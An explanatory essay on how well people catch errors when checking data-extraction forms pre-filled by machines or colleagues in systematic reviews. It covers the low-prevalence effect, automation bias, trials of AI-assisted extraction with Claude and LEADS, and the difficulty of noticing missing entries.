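The low-prevalence effect is well established in the laboratory, but it does not appear everywhere. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also cite experiments in which it disappeared without such feedback, including one where people watched for road hazards. In another, novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells, and neither group became significantly more cautious when those cells were rare. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect can reverse, and they start to put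 borderline items into the rare category. By analogy, a checker who has found no errors for an hour might start treating a harmless rounding difference as an error.

Checkers rarely receive feedback on individual entries, so the effect may be smaller in extraction than in the best-known experiments. The average of 1.8 is also probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

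Feedback cannot fully explain the effect, however. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave people no feedback and still found it. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else.

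People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. It was also associated with more false alarms, so an inattentive checker might change correct entries to wrong ones as well as miss errors. The researchers could not assign mind wandering at random, so it is hard to establish that it was the cause, and they concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too. If boredom is a large part of the problem, telling checkers to be more suspicious may do little.

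The effect of rarity has proved hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to the task, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success by mixing in trials with known targets and feedback, as an auditor might plant errors in a form, but the benefit was largely confined to the type of target added.

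Pooling several people's judgments does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling usually reduced misses when people labelled images, but not when only 10% of the images contained a target, because individuals in one of the experiments were already missing more than half of the targets. If three people each miss 55% of targets independently, a majority vote misses about 57%. A review team would do better to investigate whenever either of two checkers objects. If each checker independently misses 55% of the errors, both will miss only about 30% of them.

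All of this evidence comes from tasks in which people looked at images, and most of the comparisons involved a large gap in prevalence. A machine's error rate is more likely to fall from 10% to 2% than from 50% to 2%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, a drop of eight points would produce a shift of about 0.4, roughly a quarter of the average they reported. This is a rough extrapolation, because none of the comparisons had a gap that small, and changes at very low rates may matter more. Still, it suggests that the low-prevalence effect alone would not explain a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20%, as in the example.

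### Competing tasks and limited time

Workload could explain some of the rest. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to notice when the automation failed to correct one. They detected about a third of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the automation caught nearly all of its failures.

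In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

The simulator experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about rare errors. Its volunteers also had to divide their attention from second to second, whereas a checker can finish one field before starting the next. Applying the result to extraction assumes that checking forty fields in an hour has a similar effect to doing three tasks at once, which is plausible but untested.

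Reviewers who are short of time may also check less because rare errors take longer to find. Suppose a checker spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 entries, a little over eight hours in total. If the machine gets 10% of the entries wrong and the checker catches 60% of the errors, each error caught takes about eight minutes of checking. If the machine gets only 2% wrong, each takes about 42 minutes at the same catch rate, and about two hours if the checker catches only 20% of the errors. A reviewer with a deadline could reasonably spend that time on something else, such as contacting investigators about missing data.

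### Checks that take several steps

Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. This was the main finding of *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care. Many researchers had believed that the bias occurred only during multitasking. The single tasks in which it appeared typically required people to make a diagnosis, and it was complicated to verify that the automation was right. Lyell and Coiera call this verification complexity, and they suggest that people check less when checking takes more mental effort.

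This pattern comes from a review that compared studies that differed in many other ways. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The review gives good reason to suspect that people skip longer checks, but it cannot show that they skip them because of their length.

Software can discourage even a short check. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 medical students prescribed for invented patients on a simulated system. In every case, one of the requested medicines was dangerous for the patient. The students worked with no alerts, with correct alerts, or with faulty alerts that missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. They knew the alerts could be wrong and could easily check a drug reference that contained the answer.

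Students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of cases without alerts, but in only 15.4% with faulty alerts. They prescribed the medicine in 47.1% of cases without alerts and 77.1% with faulty alerts. Opening the reference helped, but students who had opened it still prescribed the medicine in 45.9% of cases with faulty alerts. More careful students may have been more likely to open it, so the reference itself may account for only part of the benefit.

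The same experiment is evidence against a simple link between complexity and checking. The simpler cases asked for three prescriptions, while the more complex ones asked for eight and included more facts about the patient. When alerts were faulty, students opened the crucial reference in 17.5% of the simpler cases and 13.3% of the more complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports the experiment's main results, likewise found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected errors due to automation bias. In another analysis, the students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less mental load than those who caught it, possibly because they had done less work.

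These results conflict less than they seem. The harder cases gave students more medicines to check, but each check still began with opening a single reference. The experiment therefore tested the number of checks more than the number of steps in each one. Every case also included one dangerous medicine, so the experiment cannot show what happens when errors become rare.

Even inaccurate software can help when people can check its output at a single glance. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a T among Ls while mock software drew boxes around possible targets. On displays that contained a target, they did better than people with no software, even when the boxes were right only half the time.

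Extraction forms contain both kinds of check. In the invented trial, a checker can confirm the mean pain score in about two steps, but confirming the standard deviation takes about six, from finding the table to redoing the calculation. If a checker completes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will complete a two-step check 81% of the time and a six-step check only 53% of the time, even with no loss of trust, attention or motivation.

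The machine is also likely to make more errors in the fields that take longest to check. The previous section's example had 18 errors among 900 simple entries and 32 among 100 standard deviations. If simple entries take two steps to check and standard deviations take six, the checker completes 78% of the checks but catches only 63% of the errors.

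## What trials of pre-filled data extraction forms found

The 63% in that example is invented, and measured catch rates for data extraction are hard to find. Researchers have run trials of extraction methods for two decades, first with people checking one another and more recently with a language model filling in the form. Most of these trials scored only the finished data. Those scores can show whether a team does worse when a machine fills in the form first, but not how many of the machine's errors the checker caught.

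### People checking people

In 2006, Buscemi and colleagues published the first trial of whether teams could save time by using verification instead of independent dual extraction. Verification took about a third less time. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the trial's error rates as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent dual extraction.

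Tianjing Li and colleagues published the next trial in 2019. It tested the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each extracted item to its place in the article. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods for two articles. The error rate was 17% for verification with the software, 16% for ordinary verification and 15% for independent dual extraction. Verification with the software took 46 minutes less per article than independent extraction but 20 minutes more than ordinary verification. Ordinary verification was therefore a little over an hour faster per article than independent extraction, with about one more error in every 100 items.

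Verification seems to work well for the effort it takes, but these results come from people checking a colleague's answers, and a colleague's mistakes may differ from a machine's. The error rates also describe the finished data, so they don't show how many of the first person's mistakes the second person found.

Zhu and colleagues ran a third trial, with 100 postgraduate students in China. Each student extracted data from ten trials of a drug and ten of a surgical treatment, in random order. For each trial they filled in four cells with the number of people in each group and the number in each group who had a particular side effect or complication. The researchers then paired the students, who compared their answers and discussed any differences until they agreed.

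Before comparing answers, the students had at least one wrong cell in about 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the surgical trials. Afterwards, these figures fell to about 45% and 40%. Comparing answers took a median of 27 minutes, while extracting ten trials had taken about 80 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues call the last step double-checking, but both students had already extracted the data separately, so it was independent dual extraction. The students could use their disagreements to find errors, yet the share of wrong cells fell by only about a third, from 35% to 22%. The comparison is imperfect because the "before" figures cover 99 students and the "after" figures cover only the 86 whom the researchers could pair. The journal version is titled *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024).

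The step worked much better for some errors than for others. The share of trials with a numerical error fell from 52% to 30%. The share with a mismatching error, which seems to mean that a student gave correct numbers to the wrong group, went from 10% to 13%, a rise that could be due to chance. Each trial counted in only one category, so some trials may have moved into the mismatching category once the students had fixed their numerical errors. Still, there is no sign that comparing answers reduced mismatching errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students focused on whether the numbers were correct and overlooked which group they belonged to, as someone checking a machine's entry could easily do.

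### Why error rates range from 15% to 65%

| Trial | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues | One person extracts, another verifies | 17.7% |
| | Two people extract independently | 14.5% |
| Data Abstraction Assistant | One extracts, another verifies with the software | 17% |
| | One extracts, another verifies without it | 16% |
| | Two people extract independently | 15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, by cell | One person extracts alone | 34–36% |
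| | Two people extract independently | 21–24% |
| Zhu and colleagues, by trial | One person extracts alone | 60–65% |
| | Two people extract independently | 40–45% |

Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The last four rows describe the same answers from the same students, counted in different ways. If one cell out of four is wrong, the error rate is 25% by cell and 100% by trial. This gap can widen as forms get more fields, so a figure for "studies with an error" means little without the number of fields.

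Errors also clustered within trials. Of the drug trials, 65% contained an error, but about 84% would have if each cell had been wrong independently 36% of the time. Trials with any error averaged more than two wrong cells, probably because a student who misread a table or picked the wrong outcome got several numbers wrong at once.

Researchers also define errors differently. Zhu and colleagues counted any difference from the original report as an error, except that students could use results for everyone randomised, results for only those who followed the protocol, or a mix of the two. Under a similar rule, entering 60 instead of 54 in the back pain form might not have counted as an error. Other studies count omitted items as errors, or grade errors by how much they matter.

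The participants and the papers also differed. English was not the students' first language, and not all of them had done a review before. Students with review experience made errors in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for those without. The students were also looking for side effects, which reports often describe less clearly than the main outcome. An experienced team would do far better at copying sample sizes, but might not at working out standard deviations.

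This affects the ranking of safeguards that Gartlehner drew from earlier studies. The ranking's figure of 34 to 36% for one person working alone matches the rates of the students in Zhu's trial, which is one of Gartlehner's sources. Its upper figure for verification, 24%, matches the students' rate after they had compared independent extractions. So the ranking compares students working alone with other people working in pairs, and it probably exaggerates how much a second person helps.

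An error rate from a study of AI cannot be compared with a human error rate from another study. For a fair comparison, both methods must extract the same fields from the same papers and be scored by the same rules.

### Claude's extractions in six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared human-only and AI-assisted data extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews. The reviews covered topics ranging from hospital infections to bereavement support and supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies. One team used the usual human-only process. In the other, Anthropic's Claude replaced one human by producing the first extraction, which a person then verified.

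Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each answer then compared the two sets. Where the answers differed, they checked the article to decide which was right.

| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 9.0% (8.4 to 9.6) | 11.0% (10.4 to 11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |
| Sensitivity (share of available data correctly extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
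| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. Missed items were the most common error with both methods.

This is the best evidence that a team can have a language model fill in the forms first without ending up with worse data. The reviewers were doing real work, the forms were long, and the result held for serious errors as well as trivial ones. It is weaker evidence that the AI-assisted method is more accurate. The confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but the items came from 63 studies, and one review supplied more than a third of them from only seven studies. One badly reported paper can produce dozens of errors, so the real uncertainty is larger. Differences in skill between the teams could also account for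 some of the two-point gap.

Both error rates are probably underestimates, because the adjudicators consulted the articles only when the two methods disagreed, and the methods agreed on 77.2% of the items. If Claude and a human extractor both wrongly recorded a standard deviation as 2.9 and neither verifier objected, the study would count both as correct.

The median saving of 41 minutes per study also varied between reviews. According to Gartlehner's slides, the median time fell from 184 minutes to 106 in a review of healthy lifestyle interventions, but rose from 60 to 85 in a review of nerve blocks after heart and lung surgery. The researchers acknowledge that they had trouble tracking time consistently. Even with consistent tracking, a time saving would be ambiguous, because checkers save the most time when they stop opening the papers.

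The versions of Claude were 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models should make fewer errors, but checkers may catch a smaller share of those errors.

### What the finished data cannot show

A final error rate of 9.0% could result from almost any quality of checking. Each row of the table assumes 1,000 items and a checker who never makes a correct item wrong.

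| Machine's errors before checking | Errors the checker catches | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0% | 90 |
| 120 | 30 | 25% | 90 |
| 180 | 90 | 50% | 90 |
| 360 | 270 | 75% | 90 |

Checking made no difference to the data in the first row, while in the last row the checker corrected a very poor extraction. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they score the machine's output before anyone checks it. They also need to count the correct entries that the checker changed, because the residual error rate combines these new errors with the machine errors that the checker missed.

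Neither the abstract of Gartlehner and colleagues' article nor Gartlehner's slides report how accurate Claude's unchecked output was or how many corrections the verifiers made. The slides do describe an earlier test in which Claude made six errors in 160 items from ten open-access trials, or about 4%, but that rate can't be assumed for the six reviews. If it applied there, the verifiers would have more than doubled Claude's errors. More likely, the items in the live reviews were harder.

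According to the slides, 0.8% of items in the AI-assisted data were fabricated, or about 75 values. Unless a verifier introduced some of them, they all got past a person whose job was to compare them with the paper. The human-only data also had fabricated values, in 0.5% of items.

Fabricated values, misallocated values and wrong calculations together affected 3.3% of items with either method. The slides don't classify the errors in about another 1% of human-only items, so the human-only figure may be somewhat higher. On this evidence, a person checking Claude's extractions left no more wrong entries in the data than people working without Claude. It is unclear whether this was because the person checked well or because Claude's extractions had fewer wrong entries to catch.

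A planned study may come closer. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One team of two people will extract and verify data from 100 randomised trials in children. In the other team, one person will prompt Claude and another will verify its output. Each trial has 70 items, of which 26 depend on others. If an item is wrong, the researchers will not count resulting errors in the items that depend on it.

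The researchers will keep Claude's output from before the human verification and score part of it to find out whether Claude can correct its own errors. The saved output could also show what the verifier changed, but they plan to score only items on which the two teams' final answers differ. Suppose Claude enters 2.9 and the human team has 21.3. If the verifier changes 2.9 to 21.3, the teams agree, so nobody scores the item and the catch isn't counted. If the verifier leaves 2.9 in place, the teams disagree and the miss is counted. A catch rate calculated from these items alone would make the verifier look worse than they were. Comparing Claude's first answer with the verified one on every item would largely solve this, and the researchers will already have both.

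Gartlehner and colleagues' 2025 study reports a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the AI-assisted data, even though 3.3% of items were wrong entries. The protocol, whose methods draw on that study, may also explain this discrepancy. It counts an incorrectly extracted value as a false negative, which lowers sensitivity but does not affect positive predictive value. The 2025 study probably scored most wrong values the same way, so its positive predictive value would not show what share of entries were right. Accuracy is therefore a better measure for a review team choosing a tool, and a separate figure for wrong entries is better still.

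### RobotReviewer's pre-filled judgments

Before language models could read a whole paper, reviewers were already checking pre-filled judgments of a trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in its design had distorted the result. RobotReviewer, a machine learning program from the 2010s, made these judgments from trial reports and highlighted the sentences supporting each one.

In 2019, Soboczenski and colleagues published a randomised user study with 41 volunteer reviewers. Each assessed four trial reports, and for two of them, chosen at random, the form was pre-filled with RobotReviewer's judgments and highlights. The reviewers were somewhat faster with the pre-filled forms, and they changed only 27 of the 328 pre-filled judgments (about 8%).

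It is unclear whether this was automation bias. The reviewers altered 38% of the highlights, so they were at least looking at the text. The judgments may have been mostly good, or the reviewers may have read the text with a judgment already in mind and found it reasonable. The study included an empty form for comparison, which most later research lacks, but the researchers measured time and acceptance, not accuracy. Accuracy would have been hard to define because experienced reviewers often disagree about risk of bias.

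Jardim and colleagues tested RobotReviewer in 2022 at a national public health institute, with six reviewers and 26 trials. The reviewers were about as likely to accept RobotReviewer's judgments as a colleague's (ratio of acceptance rates 1.02, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.13). This is evidence against people deferring more to a machine than to a colleague. They may defer equally to any answer already on the form, or both sets of judgments may have been good enough to accept.

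Judging risk of bias differs from copying a number, and RobotReviewer was much weaker than current models. These studies are still useful, mainly because little later work has recorded what reviewers changed.

### Extraction with and without the machine's answers

A small part of *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a trial of pre-filled extraction. The paper introduces LEADS, a language model trained on published reviews and trial records. Two medical researchers each received 90 trial publications, with four extraction tasks per publication that ranged from the study's characteristics to its results. For a random half of the tasks, they could see LEADS's answers.

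With LEADS's answers, participants were 85% accurate and took 83 seconds per task, compared with 80% and 114 seconds without them. Participants said that the answers needed checking but helped them find the right part of the paper, and that without the answers they spent much of their time reading the whole paper.

Wang and colleagues also scored LEADS's unchecked output in a separate sample. It was correct for 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results. If similar rates applied in the user study, LEADS was wrong on roughly 34 to 43% of tasks, while the researchers using it gave wrong final answers on 15%. That would mean they corrected at least 56 to 65% of its errors. This is a rough estimate, because the two samples and their scoring differed and the 15% also covers two other kinds of task. It suggests that people can improve a poor extraction a good deal, at least when the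 machine is wrong so often that it is obviously unreliable.

Despite the five-point average gain, LEADS could still have made the researchers less accurate on some tasks. Suppose LEADS was right on 60% of tasks, and the researchers were 95% accurate on those. To average 85%, they must have been 70% accurate on the tasks LEADS got wrong, which is below their 80% average without LEADS. Some of that shortfall would reflect harder tasks, and some might be the effect of seeing a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report only the averages for the user study, and it would be hard to learn much more from two participants.

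Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, asked 13 clinical research coordinators to extract information from trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run, with and without a language model's help. With AI, the coordinators worked at least 40% faster, were more accurate, and found the work less demanding. The system alone was 87.8% accurate. All three researchers work for Banting Health AI, which built the system, and they used language models to help produce the reference answers. The coordinators were preparing to run trials, not to pool trial results, so the study is indirect evidence about data extraction for reviews.

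Elicit, a company that sells review software, cites a randomised noninferiority trial, a design meant to show that one method is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. According to the company's announcement, Elicit's "hallucination rate" of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. The announcement does not state the margin, the number of reviewers, or whether anyone checked Elicit's answers before the researchers scored them.

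A hallucination rate is also a narrow measure. In Gartlehner and colleagues' AI-assisted data, fabricated values made up less than a tenth of all errors. A tool could fabricate values as rarely as people do and still take a mean from the wrong time point. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), an independent study using 20 randomised trials, also compared Elicit's extractions with a human's. This comparison tests the software, not the person who would check its output.

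### What people do with wrong suggestions

The closest experiment on wrong pre-filled numbers comes from outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table, they gave a figure for a particular year and type of emission, said it came from an AI, and asked whether it was correct. They had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

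The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to see whether early experience affected trust. Four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

| Type of error | Share who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules, such as counting the whole company's emissions and accepting totals but not percentages, appeared at the bottom of every screen. Most people still accepted a figure that matched the table but broke a rule. The 2.9 in the back pain form is this kind of error.

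But the experiment does not show that the suggestion caused the mistake. In another table the suggested figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Understanding why it was right took knowledge of how companies account for their electricity. If people were merely following the AI, they would have done well on that table. They seem to have found the accounting rules difficult, and might have done just as badly with an empty box. Each rate in the table is also based on very few examples, since only four of the seven suggestions were wrong.

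Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, as a reviewer correcting an extraction form does. The extra effort made them reject fewer suggestions than participants who could reject a figure without replacing it, so they let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

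People also spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a review team couldn't use the time spent on a field to tell where a checker had difficulty. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of people made no clear difference.

Seeing three errors in a row at the start did not make people warier afterwards. This is surprising if trust comes from experience, though three tables may be too few to learn much from. Existing attitudes mattered more. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall, partly because the study made more than half of the last seven suggestions wrong. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could cause more errors than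 it prevents.

To isolate anchoring in data extraction, a trial must compare empty fields with fields pre-filled with values known to be wrong. Wang and colleagues included empty fields but did not separate out the tasks on which LEADS was wrong. Beck and colleagues knew which values were wrong but showed every participant a suggestion. Soboczenski and colleagues used both empty and pre-filled forms, but for judgments without an agreed right answer. No published trial appears to have combined these elements for data extraction, so nobody yet knows how often reviewers accept a wrong pre-filled value when they would have entered the correct one in an empty field.

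## Wrong entries and missing entries

A result that the machine left out is harder for a checker to notice than a wrong value, because there is no entry to question. Missed items were the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' live reviews, with or without Claude. Psychologists who study automation have long separated these two problems, but their terms for them, omission and commission, mean something different in studies of data extraction.

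### Two meanings of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, define errors of commission and omission as errors made by the person using an automated aid. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, and an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not alert them to it.

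In data extraction, "errors" usually means the machine's errors. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) conclude in *What level of automation is “good enough”?* that language models mostly made errors of omission, meaning that the models left information out. Their benchmark involved no checkers. It is clearer to call the machine's errors "wrong entries" and "missing entries", and to keep "omission" and "commission" for how the checker responds to them.

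Suppose the back pain review also collects disability scores at 12 weeks, which the trial report gives in a second table. The machine fills in the pain fields but creates no row for disability.

| The machine's fault | If the checker catches it | If the checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry: 2.9 as the standard deviation | They change it to 21.3 | Error of commission |
| Missing entry: no row for disability | They add the row | Error of omission |

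A person starting from an empty form might also have overlooked the second table, so researchers need a comparison group that works without the machine to tell whether the machine caused the oversight.

### Events that an automated aid did not announce

Skitka and colleagues had such a group when they asked 80 students to fly a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and told students what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

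Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

The first result is strong evidence that the aid made people less watchful. The 65% figure has no comparison group because students without the aid had no instructions to follow, but they would presumably have pressed few of those buttons unprompted. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

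The rates themselves would not carry over to data extraction. The joystick needed constant attention, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away could miss an event entirely. A person checking extracted data can read the trial report for as long as they want.

A second experiment in Skitka's report suggests that the two errors need different remedies. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and some received training about both errors and how to prevent them. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events as often as everyone else. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced either error. The training may have helped only with wrong instructions because seeing an instruction reminds a trained person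 to check it, whereas nothing on the screen shows when the aid has missed something.

### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment allows a closer comparison, because every case with faulty alerts gave students one chance to make each error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives error rates for each student's nine cases, including those in which the researchers interrupted the student.

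| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of omission: prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Error of commission: left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With faulty alerts, students made more errors of omission (missing a dangerous medicine the software did not flag) than of commission (acting on a false alert). The gap was 13.5 percentage points, but it was statistically significant only in the interrupted cases. The dangerous medicines were hard to spot anyway, since students working without alerts missed about half of them. False alerts had the larger effect on decisions, raising the error rate by 57 points compared with having no alerts, while missing alerts raised it by 29.

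In this experiment, errors of commission left gaps in the prescription, and errors of omission left something harmful in it. The same can happen in extraction. A checker who deletes a correct row because the software marked it as a duplicate makes an error of commission that results in missing data.

### Checking from the form and from the source

People usually check a pre-filled form one field at a time, looking for each value in the paper. They can discover this way that 2.9 is a standard error, but they stop at the last filled field. If the form has no row for disability, nothing in it prompts them to look at the second table, so they could check every entry perfectly and never learn that the investigators had measured disability. In a trial with three treatment groups, they could likewise confirm two complete columns without noticing that the third group has no column.

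*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about summaries written by language models. A summary can be accurate throughout and still omit a decision or condition that changes the meaning, and the omission leaves no text to inspect.

To find missing entries, the checker has to work in the other direction, from the source to the form. They start with the protocol's list of required data, in this example pain, disability and falls, all at 12 weeks. They then read the methods section for the trial's groups, outcomes and time points, and go through each table, figure and paragraph of results. They check whether the protocol requires each result and whether the form contains it.

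| Result in the trial report | Required? | In the form? | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 12 weeks, in the results table | Yes | Yes | Checks the values |
| Pain at six months, in the same table | No | No | Nothing |
| Disability at 12 weeks, in the second table | Yes | No row | Adds a row |
| Two falls in the exercise group by 12 weeks, in the text | Yes | "Not reported" | Enters 2 |

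The checker would need the protocol's list to tell that the machine was right to leave out pain at six months and wrong to leave out disability. The methods section can also show that the investigators measured an outcome but never reported it, which is a reason to write to them.

The time needed to look for missing entries depends on the length of the paper, not the form. Suppose a form has 12 filled fields and the checker spends 30 seconds on each, which takes six minutes. If the paper contains 60 results and the checker spends 15 seconds on each, working from the source adds 15 minutes, plus the time to read the surrounding text.

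These figures are only illustrative, but the check would probably use up some of the time the machine saves. In Gartlehner and colleagues' reviews, the median saving was 41 minutes per study, so the team would still save time if the check took an extra 15 minutes.

Software can make the same comparison much faster. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) describes a program that searches a patient's records for sentences that clinicians would normally include in a summary but that a machine-written summary does not cover. The program takes 17.7 to 19.5 seconds per summary.

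But machines seem to have trouble with missing information too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, built 500 pairs of clinical notes for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In each pair, one note had a single fact added, altered or removed. They had a language model judge the notes against a transcript of the consultation, using eight sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model rated the flawed note as worse in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

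The model did better when it worked from the source, first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the original eight. These results support checking from the source, but even the version that flagged more missed most of the incomplete notes, so a team could not rely on it to replace a person's check.

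### A blank, "not reported" and an absent row

The machine can leave out the two falls in three ways, and each presents the checker with a different task.

A blank field is the easiest to notice, because the gap is a reason to open the paper. It is also ambiguous. The machine may have found nothing, failed to read a table, or treated the field as not applicable.

An entry of "not reported" looks complete, but it is a claim about the whole paper. A checker can show that 2.9 is the wrong standard deviation by reading one footnote, but to confirm that a trial did not report falls, they have to search the full text and any supplementary files. If the entry is wrong and they accept it without searching, the result is missing data, but the error is still one of commission because they followed a false statement from the machine.

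When the machine leaves out a row, nothing on the form shows that it is missing. A form with a fixed row for every outcome in the protocol helps, because a missed outcome then shows up as a blank. Rows for treatment groups and subgroups are harder to set in advance because their number varies from trial to trial.

The checker should also distinguish all three from zero. A trial whose investigators looked for falls and found none provides evidence about safety, while a trial that never mentions falls does not. If someone later changes "not reported" to 0, the treatment will look safer in the review than the evidence shows.

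### Which fault is more common

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested three language models on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses. They measured precision, the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall, the share of the required items that the model found. These were the results for statistical data, such as sample sizes, means and standard deviations:

| Model | General prompt: precision | General prompt: recall | Tailored prompt: precision | Tailored prompt: recall |
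|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 21% | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 45% | 95% | 76% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 39% | 92% | 70% |

The models' entries were usually correct, but the models often left results out. With the tailored prompt, Gemini would extract about 76 of every 100 results correctly, get about four wrong and leave out about 20. A checker who looked only at the filled fields and corrected every wrong entry would raise the number of correct results from 76 to 80.

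Across all the models, prompts and types of data, 88% of the errors were missing fields and 10% were incorrect values. The 88% figure probably overstates the problem for a real review team, because the general prompt asked for relevant outcomes without naming them, whereas a review's form normally specifies the outcomes. A model that overlooks one outcome can also leave several fields missing.

The tailored prompts, which named the outcomes, raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points across all types of data. Asking a model to review its own work raised recall by only 1.8 points. As in Fox and colleagues' experiment, a list of what to look for helped more than a general request to check.

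Missing results make a meta-analysis less precise and, like wrong ones, can bias it if the machine doesn't miss them at random. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak found that models had particular trouble with information in the running text. If investigators tend to put their impressive results in tables and mention disappointing ones only in the text, the missing entries would make treatments look better than they are.

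The pattern is less consistent in studies of ambient AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports omissions in 18% of those drafts, hallucinations (invented information) in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. Accidental inclusions were details from the conversation that the scribe recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person.

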